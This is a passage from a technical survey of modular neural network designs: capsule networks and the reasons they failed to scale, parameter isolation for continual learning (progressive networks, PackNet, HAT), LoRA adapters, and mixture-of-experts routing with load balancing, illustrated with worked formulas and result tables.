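weights. With 1,000 classes in place of ten, it would have 147 million. Larger pictures make this worse because they need more lower capsules. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, put the total for ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels at 44 billion, which implies about 346,000 lower capsules. The votes take up memory too. At that size, one picture would produce about 5.5 billion numbers before routing began.

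Designers can shrink the first capsule layer, as Mitterreiter and colleagues did in their experiments, but the number of matrices still grows with the number of capsules in one layer times the number in the other. Self-attention, which transformers use to pass information between parts of an input, shares its matrices across all positions. By Mitterreiter and colleagues' formulas, ignoring constant factors, two layers of 1,000 capsules with 16 numbers per capsule need about 256 million weights, while self-attention on vectors of the same size needs a few hundred and runs about 16 times faster.

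Capsules also fitted badly with the available tools. Barham and Isard ran into this problem in their own research on capsules, and in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) they used it to illustrate a wider argument that existing hardware and software hold back unusual designs. Ordinary processors ran the capsule operations reasonably well, but nearly all machine learning research uses accelerators such as GPUs. These depend on a small set of hand-optimised routines for common operations, and there was no such routine for capsules.

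Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate new routines automatically. Even after an hour of searching, the code generated for an ordinary convolution could be eight times slower than the best available. One compiler took about 17 minutes to beat a hand-tuned routine for a single operation, and a full network may contain many. The easiest and fastest option was to build capsules out of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main software frameworks, already supported, but that meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed.

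Engineers have since designed hardware for capsule networks. *CapsAcc* (Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique) proposed a dedicated chip, and *FastCaps* (2025) removes some of the network's weights and simplifies the routing so that the network fits on a reprogrammable chip. Both run networks that are already trained, so they do little for a researcher who wants to train a large capsule network and find out whether it works.

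### Looking for the trees

Mitterreiter and colleagues asked whether capsule networks build parse trees even at sizes existing hardware can handle. They trained 121 versions of the 2017 design on shifted MNIST digits or CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers.

If a network builds trees, a lower capsule should send its output to different places for different pictures. A wheel belongs to a car in one photograph and to a bicycle in another. Mitterreiter and colleagues therefore measured how much each share varied, compared with an ideal router that sends everything to a single upper capsule and uses all $n$ of them equally often:

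$$\mathrm{dyr} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(c_j)$ is the standard deviation, across pictures, of the share going to upper capsule $j$. The ideal router scores 1, and a network that uses the same shares for every picture scores 0. With two upper capsules, the ideal shares alternate between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5. Shares that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have a standard deviation of 0.05 and score 0.1. Multiplying the score by $n$ gives the effective number of destinations.

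For a network with five layers of capsules, averaged over ten training runs and tested on affNIST, the results were:

| Routing between layers | Working capsules in the upper layer | Effective destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 1.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 1.8 |
| 4 and 5 (the digits) | 10 of 10 | 3.8 |

In the middle of the network, the routing hardly varied from one picture of a digit to the next, and it varied even less on CIFAR-10. The capsules did not behave like parts either. All 16 in the first layer were active for every picture, so none of them represented something that some digits have and others lack. When the researchers rotated or stretched a digit, the lengths of the capsule vectors changed, although length was supposed to show only whether a part was present.

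Many capsules had also died, meaning that their output stayed near zero for every picture. In one of the deeper networks, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute this to the gradient. The update to a capsule's outgoing matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the training signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to those matrices, so once both are close to zero, neither can recover. The digit capsules in the last layer don't die this way because the labels in the training data act on them directly.

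So only the capsules whose roles were specified by the labels had dependable roles. This resembles the result for EMO, the mixture-of-experts model in which a special training objective made the experts separable. The capsule networks' objective did not require a middle capsule to represent a nose or a wheel. Researchers hoped that routing would produce such capsules, but it did not in the networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues tested.

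The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% with two layers of routing to 43% with six, although depth should have helped a network that builds hierarchies. On affNIST, the networks also did better without routing. All 21 of the best designs were more accurate with fixed equal shares than with routing by agreement, for example 92% versus 88%.

On CIFAR-10, routing did at least as well as equal shares in every design that Mitterreiter and colleagues list, although they write that equal shares won there too. Three of the deeper networks scored between 13% and 21% without routing, when guessing would give 10%. So routing seems to help on harder pictures, even if it does not build trees. The experiments also did not test matrix capsules. Hinton and colleagues had already encountered dead capsules in 2018 and avoided them with a training objective whose demands increased gradually.

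Of the two remaining explanations for why capsules never spread, the hardware explanation accounts for the lack of large experiments. Researchers could not easily try ten variants of a network that was slow to run once, and the ImageNet test planned in 2018 was the kind of work that Barham and Isard found impractical. But poor tools can't explain why networks small enough to train on one GPU failed to form trees, or why extra layers made them worse. Faster routines also wouldn't reduce the number of matrices. Mitterreiter and colleagues found no capsule result on ImageNet better than 60% accuracy, from 2019, compared with about 90% for the leading transformers and convolutional networks.

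The routing's failure therefore explains more than hardware does, at least for the 2017 design. Hardware may still have mattered indirectly. Matrix capsules worked well on images of toys, and with better tools someone might have found a version that worked on photographs.

### GLOM and the capsules that remain

In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) accepted that capsules had not scaled well, citing Barham and Isard, and contrasted them with ideas such as transformers "which just want to work". He thought their fundamental weakness was that each capsule is permanently reserved for one type of part. A designer then has to decide whether a car's headlight and an eye are the same type. If one capsule covers both, its output doesn't show whether the part belongs to a car or a face. If they have separate capsules, the network can't reuse what they have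 in common, such as coming in pairs on the front of something.

This objection applies to any design that gives each function its own module, because functions rarely have clear boundaries. Hinton responded by dropping the reserved capsules. The paper describes an imaginary system called GLOM, which places an identical column of networks at every location in the picture. Each column holds about five vectors, for levels such as nostril, nose, face and person. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with the most similar of these neighbors given the most weight.

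Repeated averaging should produce islands of nearly identical vectors. All locations on a face would share a face vector, and those on the nose would also share a nose vector. These islands would form the tree without any routing. But in trying to keep the hierarchy, Hinton gave up the modules, because the nose would be a pattern of activity that any column can produce, with no parameters of its own. A developer could perhaps read such a tree, but could not remove the network's knowledge of noses by deleting a part.

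GLOM has not become a practical system either. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried a small version on objects made of ellipses. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, write that an implementation has remained elusive. Their earlier attempt relied on copying a large pretrained vision network. When they trained it to classify images without that network, its vectors became nearly identical. They report that a new version can recover part-whole hierarchies and learn from a single training example, but they leave the measurements to a later paper.

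Capsule research continues on a small scale. *MSPCaps* (2025) combines capsules with a conventional convolutional network and reports the best results among capsule networks, a much lower standard than the best results overall. *SynDaCaTE* (2025) provides artificial data for testing whether a network infers wholes from parts. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) uses routing to combine sources as different as financial news and elevation maps. The routing gives more weight to signals that agree, and the paper explicitly drops the idea that one signal is part of another. A person can still inspect what each source contributes, but mainly because a separate encoder network processes each source before the capsules combine them.

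## Separate parameters for each task in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. The tasks give designers a simpler way to divide the work than capsule networks had. In a method called parameter isolation, they reserve some parameters for each task, and training on other tasks can't change them. This prevents the network from losing old skills, but early designs either grew too fast or ran out of free parameters, and someone had to specify the current task. The idea survived in a reduced form, as small adapters attached to a large monolithic model.

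### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. Consider a tiny network with two weights:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$ solve it. Task B then requires the input (1, 0) to give 3. Since the second input is zero, training changes only $w_1$, which rises from 1 to 3. The output for task B is now correct, but the output for task A has gone from 2 to 4.

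The network could solve both tasks with weights of 3 and −1. Training on task B did not reach these weights because it reduced only the error on task B.

According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), researchers widely thought that forgetting was unavoidable in such networks. The paper's method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), slows learning on the weights that matter most for old tasks. This reduces forgetting, but the important weights can still drift.

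Parameter isolation rules out forgetting. In the example, a designer could freeze both weights at 1 and add a third, $w_3$, which also multiplies $x_1$ but is switched on only for task B. Training sets $w_3$ to 2, so task B gives 1 + 2 = 3, and task A still gives 2 because nothing it depends on has changed. This requires an extra weight and a switch. If $w_3$ stays on during task A, the answer is 4 again.

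### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, applied this idea to whole networks. A progressive network starts as a single ordinary network, called a column. When a second task arrives, the designer freezes the first column and adds a new one, which also receives the outputs of the old column's layers. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

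$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i-1}$ is the output of the layer below in the same column, $W_{k,i}$ holds the column's own weights, $U_{k,j,i}$ holds the weights of the connections from an older column $j$, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so learning a new task cannot affect performance on an old one.

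Rusu and colleagues tested the design on games, which each network learned by trial and error. They measured a network's score over all of its training on a new game, as a percentage of the score of a network with no earlier training. The table gives the mean, with the median in brackets.

| Network | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another game, then fully fine-tuned | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
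| Two columns, the old one random and untrained | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| Two columns, the old one trained on another game | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |
| Four columns | not tested | 141% (116%) | not tested |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new data. Judged by the medians, progressive networks learned new games only slightly better than fine-tuned ones, and the 491% comes from a few mazes with very large gains. But earlier training helped progressive networks more consistently, on 8 of 12 Atari games compared with 5 of 12 for fine-tuning. A progressive network could also still play the old game afterwards, whereas fine-tuning overwrites the weights needed to play it. All these figures average the best 3 of 25 runs, so typical runs were probably worse.

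The design's weakness is its size. The second column needs one set of cross-connections, the third needs two, and the tenth needs nine. Ten equal columns therefore need 10 column blocks and

$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 9 = \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

sets of cross-connections. If each set is about as large as a column, the total is 55 times the size of the original network. Ten unconnected networks would also never forget, and they would take up less than a fifth of the space. So the cross-connections have to earn their cost through better learning, and on most games the gain was modest. Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its capacity than the last, and suggested pruning the excess.

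### Packing tasks into one network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, kept the network at a fixed size. Their method relies on the fact that a trained network usually has many weights it can do without. It proceeds in steps:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
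4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, which can also use the frozen ones, and repeat.

For each task, the system stores a mask that records which weights to switch on. The main experiment began with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and added the recognition of bird species, car models and flowers. These are the error rates when each round of pruning removed 75% of the current task's weights:

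| Task | Retrain only the last layer | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Storage | 562 MB | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

Learning without Forgetting, an earlier method, updates the shared weights while trying to keep the network's old outputs unchanged. PackNet was more accurate on every task and came within about two and a half points of separate networks, at little more than a quarter of their size.

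PackNet also did well against joint training, which is unusual for a modular design. Mallya and Lazebnik added Places365, a set of 1.8 million pictures of scenes, to the ImageNet network. PackNet's error rate on ImageNet was 30.9%, compared with 33.5% for a network that other researchers had trained on both datasets at once. On Places365, PackNet was slightly worse, at 47.0% compared with 46.0%. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest that the joint network was held back by the difficulty of choosing how much of each dataset to mix in, so a better mixture might have narrowed PackNet's lead on ImageNet.

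But a network of fixed size fills up. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free, task $n$ gets a share of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^{\,n-1}$$

The first task gets 25% of the network, and the tenth gets 0.25 × 0.075, or about 1.9%. Mallya and Lazebnik saw the effect with only three added tasks. In a version that pruned only half the weights after ImageNet, 67 million of 134 million were free for the first new task, about 50 million for the second and 37 million for the third. The error on cars rose from 16.0% when cars came first to 18.3% when they came second and 19.9% when they came third.

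The decline is smaller than the shares alone would imply, because a late task can also use everything the network learned from earlier tasks. In another test, the network reached an error of 17.8% on the cars task using only 5% of its weights, compared with 15.8% without pruning after training. Still, how well a system performs a task should not depend on the order in which tasks arrive.

### Masks that the network learns

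PackNet prunes by a fixed percentage, whether a task is easy or hard. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) introduced HAT, which learns how much of the network to use for each task. HAT gives every neuron a gate for each task, with a value $a$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's output. Training pushes these values towards 0 or 1, so that a neuron is either on or off for a given task. A penalty discourages the use of new neurons for each task, but it doesn't apply to neurons already used for earlier tasks.

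When a new task arrives, the method scales down the gradient $g_{ij}$ of the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$:

$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\big]\,g_{ij}$$

Here each $a$ is a neuron's highest gate value on any earlier task. If an earlier task used both neurons, the bracket is zero and the weight cannot change. If at least one of them was unused in every earlier task, the weight can change freely. This doesn't affect the earlier tasks, because the weight between two neurons has no effect when either is switched off.

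In the main experiment, networks learned eight sets of images in sequence, including digits, faces, clothing and traffic signs. All the methods had the same budget of 7.1 million parameters. The score was 0 for matching a network trained on all the tasks jointly and −1 for guessing. If guessing gives 10% accuracy and joint training 90%, for example, a score of −0.25 means 70%. After eight tasks, averaged over ten runs, the results were:

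| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| HAT | −0.06 |
| Progressive network | −0.11 |
| PathNet, which reserves a path through the network for each task | −0.17 |
| EWC | −0.25 |
| Ordinary training, one task after another | −0.66 |

Progressive networks and PathNet cannot forget, so their lower accuracy comes from learning each task less well with the small share of parameters they could give it. HAT did best in this experiment because it divided the same parameter budget more flexibly, but even HAT was slightly less accurate than joint training. Parameter isolation makes up for not being able to train on all the tasks together.

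Networks with flexible masks still have limited capacity. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods of this kind work well while there is spare capacity but degrade drastically once a long series of tasks has used it up. It therefore allows small, controlled changes to the weights of old tasks, giving up some isolation so that the network can keep learning.

### Task labels and frozen skills

All three designs need a task identifier to select the right column or mask. Serrà and colleagues call this identifier crucial to how the network operates. It is easy to supply in a laboratory, where each test image comes from a known dataset. But a general assistant may get a single question that mixes chemistry, French and arithmetic. PackNet cannot run several tasks in one pass, because each needs its own mask.

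Later designs try to infer the task, and some also share parameters between tasks. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, attach small sets of trained vectors, called prompts, to a frozen image model. Most such methods give each task its own prompts. Theirs lets all tasks draw on a common pool, and the network gets no task label during testing. It reached 95.0% on one benchmark and 79.0% on another, against 94.5% and 77.2% for the best methods with separate prompts. The title's question remains fairly open, though, because two earlier methods with a shared pool did worse than every method with separate prompts. Sharing therefore helps only when something else protects old knowledge.

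Freezing also prevents old skills from improving. If a network learns to recognise cars and later lorries, the second task might teach it something useful about wheels, but the frozen car weights cannot change to use it.

For safety, the effect of removing these parts is more interesting. Deleting the newest column of a progressive network leaves exactly the network that existed before the last task, and the same is true of PackNet's newest weights, so the result is completely predictable. Removing an older part also affects the later tasks that depend on it. For example, deleting PackNet's ImageNet weights would also damage its performance on the bird, car and flower tasks. The transfer between tasks that made these designs attractive therefore makes their parts harder to separate.

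### Rehearsal and large pretrained models

A simpler way to prevent forgetting is rehearsal, also called replay, which mixes some old data into the new training. In the two-weight example, training on both examples together leads to weights of 3 and −1, which work for both tasks without an extra weight or a switch. But rehearsal requires the old data, and Mallya and Lazebnik point out that storage limits or data rights may rule out keeping it.

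Rehearsal seems to work especially well on large pretrained models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The models learned sets of ten tasks in sequence. With 20% of the old data mixed in, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points for a pretrained model called GR00T N1.5 and 24.5 points for a small network trained from scratch. With 2% of the old data, it fell by roughly 10 to 20 points for the pretrained models and 40 to 50 for the small networks.

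Pretraining alone did not prevent forgetting. Without old data, the two pretrained models lost 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks, and EWC made little difference. With replay, performance on old tasks sometimes improved. Pi0, the other pretrained model, gained about 7 points on earlier tasks in one set, which a network with frozen parts could not have done. The study did not include parameter isolation, and the tasks within each set were fairly similar, so it does not show which approach is better for unrelated tasks.

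Skills that the robots seemed to have forgotten also came back after a few steps of fine-tuning. This helps continual learning, but it is a problem for anyone trying to remove a dangerous skill from a model, because a model can perform poorly at a skill while the knowledge is still in its weights.

Rehearsal may also help with learning new tasks, which was the other purpose of progressive networks. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), which studied tasks with little training data, argues that the benefit of reusing old parameters once fades during training, whereas replayed data keeps reinforcing what the tasks have in common.

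### Adapters and LoRA

According to the same paper, isolating tasks in language models now usually means training a separate LoRA adapter for each task. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the original network stays fixed. Rusu and colleagues had already used "adapter" for the small networks that carried signals from old columns to new ones. In later designs, the frozen part is a large general model, and the adapter is tiny by comparison.

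Early adapters were extra layers, and they slowed the model down. In one test with short inputs, they added 21% to 30% to the running time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, which is short for low-rank adaptation, avoided the extra layers by learning a change to the existing weights:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ is a frozen weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these to the size of the layer's output. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change to the layer can be, and the constant $\alpha$ scales that change. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

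Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, would train

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

parameters. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains

$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

which is about 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 GB in total, instead of 35 TB.

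LoRA avoids most of what held back the earlier designs. Adapters need no connections to each other, so ten of them take up ten times the space of one, and they do not use up free weights in a fixed network. The user or the application usually chooses the adapter, so the system does not have to identify the task. Most importantly, LoRA does not compete with monolithic training, because the adapter only adjusts a monolithic model that already has most of the needed abilities.

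### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, using Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on billions of words of raw code or mathematical text in some runs, and on a much smaller set of questions with answers in others. The table shows the best scores on tests of programming and grade-school mathematics, with LoRA at a high rank of 256.

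| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the small datasets, but only at high rank, and fell short of it on the large ones. At the more usual rank of 16, it scored 35.8% on the programming questions. Biderman and colleagues suggest that LoRA fell short because full fine-tuning makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

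LoRA also preserved more of the model's other abilities. After training on raw code, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematical text, the two averages were almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is too high. An adapted model can forget even though its original weights are frozen, because the adapter changes every answer while it is switched on. Switching the adapter off fully restores the old behaviour.

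Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is more favourable to LoRA. In its experiments, LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Using a large batch of examples in each training step also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and LoRA did worse when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which pass information between words. Biderman and colleagues had adapted all the main types of layer, so the amount of data probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the choice of layers.

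In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training provides. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each gives about 320,000 right-or-wrong signals, or at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model the lab used has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them.

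Newer work supports the view that capacity is the main limit. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter has a finite storage capacity, which rises with its rank. But *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that adapters, especially high-rank ones, often use far less than their available rank, so raising the rank may help less than expected. Improved versions of LoRA have not clearly solved this. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them and found that all performed within 1% to 2% of plain LoRA once each had a suitable learning rate.

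### Many adapters on one model

A developer can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which makes an adapted model as fast as the original, but the merged model then serves only one task at a time. To serve many at once, the system keeps the adapters separate. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which requests from different customers go through the shared model together. At each adapted layer, the system uses each customer's adapter to compute a small correction for that customer's request and adds it to the shared layer's output.

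*S-LoRA* (2023) served thousands of adapters from one machine in this way, and common software for running language models now supports it. Apple offers LoRA training to outside developers who build on its models, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). The remaining problems are mostly practical. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that a few adapters attract much of the demand and that mixing adapters of different ranks slows the system. Moving adapters between machines to balance the load cut the number of processors needed by up to half.

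Adapters are widely adopted, and by that measure they are a clear success for modularity. They are also strongly separable, since removing one restores the original model exactly, but that model still has whatever it learned in pretraining. A developer could keep dangerous material out of pretraining and teach it to an adapter later. However, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, warns that an adapter may be too small to learn that much.

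## Mixture-of-experts models

Adapters attach to an already trained monolithic model, whereas the parallel experts in a mixture-of-experts model train with their router and the rest of the network from the start. Of the modular designs, this one has come closest to replacing the ordinary monolithic network in large language models. It began in 1991 as a way to divide a problem into parts. Much later, it spread because it lets a model have more parameters without doing more computation.

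### Competing experts

A single network that learns several subtasks tends to learn slowly, because changes that help with one subtask interfere with the others. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, tried to prevent this with a set of small expert networks and a router, which they called a gate. For every input, the gate gave each expert $i$ a share $p_i$. They did not assign inputs to experts in advance, so the division of labour had to be learned during training.

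Whether it found one depended on how the designers measured the error. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ and compared the blend with the correct answer $d$:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big(d - \sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big)^2$$

Each expert then learns to correct whatever the others get wrong, and many experts end up working on every input. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the shares as the probabilities of using one expert alone, and minimised the average error:

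$$E_{\text{compete}} = \sum_i p_i\,(d - o_i)^2$$

In the earlier example of two modules with outputs of 6 and 7 and scores of 0.75 and 0.25, blending pushed the second module away from the correct answer, 7. Under the second formula, the second module's error is zero, so its output stays at 7. The first module's output moves towards 7, and the gate shifts some of the first module's share to the second, whose error is below the weighted average of 0.75. For the experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a refined version of this formula that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.

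They tested the system on recordings of 75 speakers. It had to tell four vowels apart using two measurements of each sound. The vowels formed two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could separate vowels only with a single straight line. In a typical run, one expert handled one pair and two experts shared the other, which is the division a person would have chosen. Accuracy on new speakers was 90%, the same as for single networks of similar size, but the mixtures needed only about 1,100 passes through the training data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the single networks.

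In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with shares close to zero. This did no harm on such a simple task, but it became a serious problem once designers wanted thousands of experts and needed all of them to be useful.

### One token through a modern layer

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the mixture from a whole model into a layer that fits inside a larger one. In a transformer, it usually replaces the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The layer works in steps:

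1. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$, which gives one score $h_i$ for each expert.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and ignores the other experts.
3. It converts the remaining scores into positive weights $g_i$ that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs.
5. In many recent models, one or more shared experts also process every token, and the layer adds their outputs to the total.

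With $T$ for the set of chosen experts and $E^{(s)}_j$ for the shared ones, this becomes

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_j E^{(s)}_j(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(h_i)}{\sum_{m \in T}\exp(h_m)}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. Real outputs are long vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Expert | Router score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
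| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | not computed |
| 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | not computed |

The weighted sum is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. If a shared expert adds 2, the layer's output is 14.7. The next mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so the same token may take quite a different route there.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the layer to a single expert per token. Its router converts all four scores into weights before it chooses, so expert 3 gets a weight of 0.64 and the output is 6.4. If the router kept one score first and converted it afterwards, the weight would always be 1, and training could not adjust the router based on how good its choice was. Shazeer and colleagues had suspected that a router needs at least two active experts to learn, but the 2021 results showed that one is enough.

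When two or more experts are active, the weighted sum also brings back the blending that Jacobs and colleagues had rejected.

### More parameters for the same computation

By 2017 the purpose of the design had changed. Shazeer and colleagues noted that the number of parameters limits how much a network can learn, and that running all of them on every word takes a lot of computation. They trained language models that each used four experts per word and about the same amount of computation, and varied only the total number of experts.

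| Experts | Parameters, excluding the vocabulary layers | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 |

After the same number of passes through the data, the best previously published model had a perplexity of 34.7 and needed about 17 times as much computation per word as the largest of these mixture-of-experts models. On a larger set of news text, performance improved with more experts up to 65,536, then got slightly worse at 131,072.

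The new aim, which Fedus and colleagues stated as their guiding principle, was to "maximize the parameter count" in a simple and computationally efficient way. On the same hardware, a Switch model took 63 hours to reach a set level of quality, while a larger conventional model took 131.

Two numbers now describe the size of such a model. The total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and the active count, the parameters that process any one token, determines most of the computation. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, described Mixtral 8x7B, which picks two of eight experts in every layer. It has 47 billion parameters rather than 8 × 7 = 56 billion, because only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies. If $S$ is the size of everything the tokens share and $E$ is the size of one expert across all layers, then

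$$S + 8E = 47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S + 2E = 13$$

which gives about 5.7 billion for $E$ and only 1.7 billion for $S$. With 13 billion active parameters, Mixtral scored 70.6% on a broad knowledge test and 74.4% on grade-school mathematics. Llama 2 70B, a conventional model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters on every token, scored 69.9% and 69.6%.

Later models made the active share much smaller. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including two that the Qwen team released in 2026, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. As their names indicate, each has 35 billion parameters and activates 3 billion.

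| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9% |

The Qwen models in the table are small. Command A+, the 2026 model in which Salomone and colleagues switched off groups of experts, has 218 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues write that mixture-of-experts models are now scaling to trillions. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call the design the dominant choice for scaling language models and say developers adopt it mainly for efficiency.

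Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so a developer normally has to keep all of them loaded. Some researchers still want experts for different subjects to be separable, so that a developer who only needed a coding assistant could load a fraction of the model.

### Router collapse and the load-balancing loss

Without a mechanism to balance the load, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that experts chosen more often get more training, improve faster and are then sent even more tokens. This is called router collapse. In one such model with 256 experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 when the load was balanced. A model with only 32 experts had done equally well, so most of the extra capacity was wasted.

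Collapse also slows computation. Developers spread the experts over many processors, and the other processors have to wait for the busiest one. Fedus and colleagues therefore limited how many tokens each expert could process. With 800 tokens, four experts and a 25% margin, the limit is 250 tokens per expert. If the router sends 400 tokens to the same expert, 150 of them skip the layer.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. In the version that Fedus and colleagues used, $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert:

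$$L_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

With four experts, one chosen per token, and probabilities that match the actual choices, the loss takes these values:

| Where the tokens go | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all four experts | 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) | 1 |
| Evenly to two experts | 4 × (2 × ½ × ½) | 2 |
| All to one expert | 4 × (1 × 1) | 4 |

Training adds this loss to the main error after multiplying it by a small number, such as 0.01. The fractions $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient, but the probabilities have one. The gradient lowers each expert's probability in proportion to the number of tokens it received, so it lowers the busiest expert's probability most.

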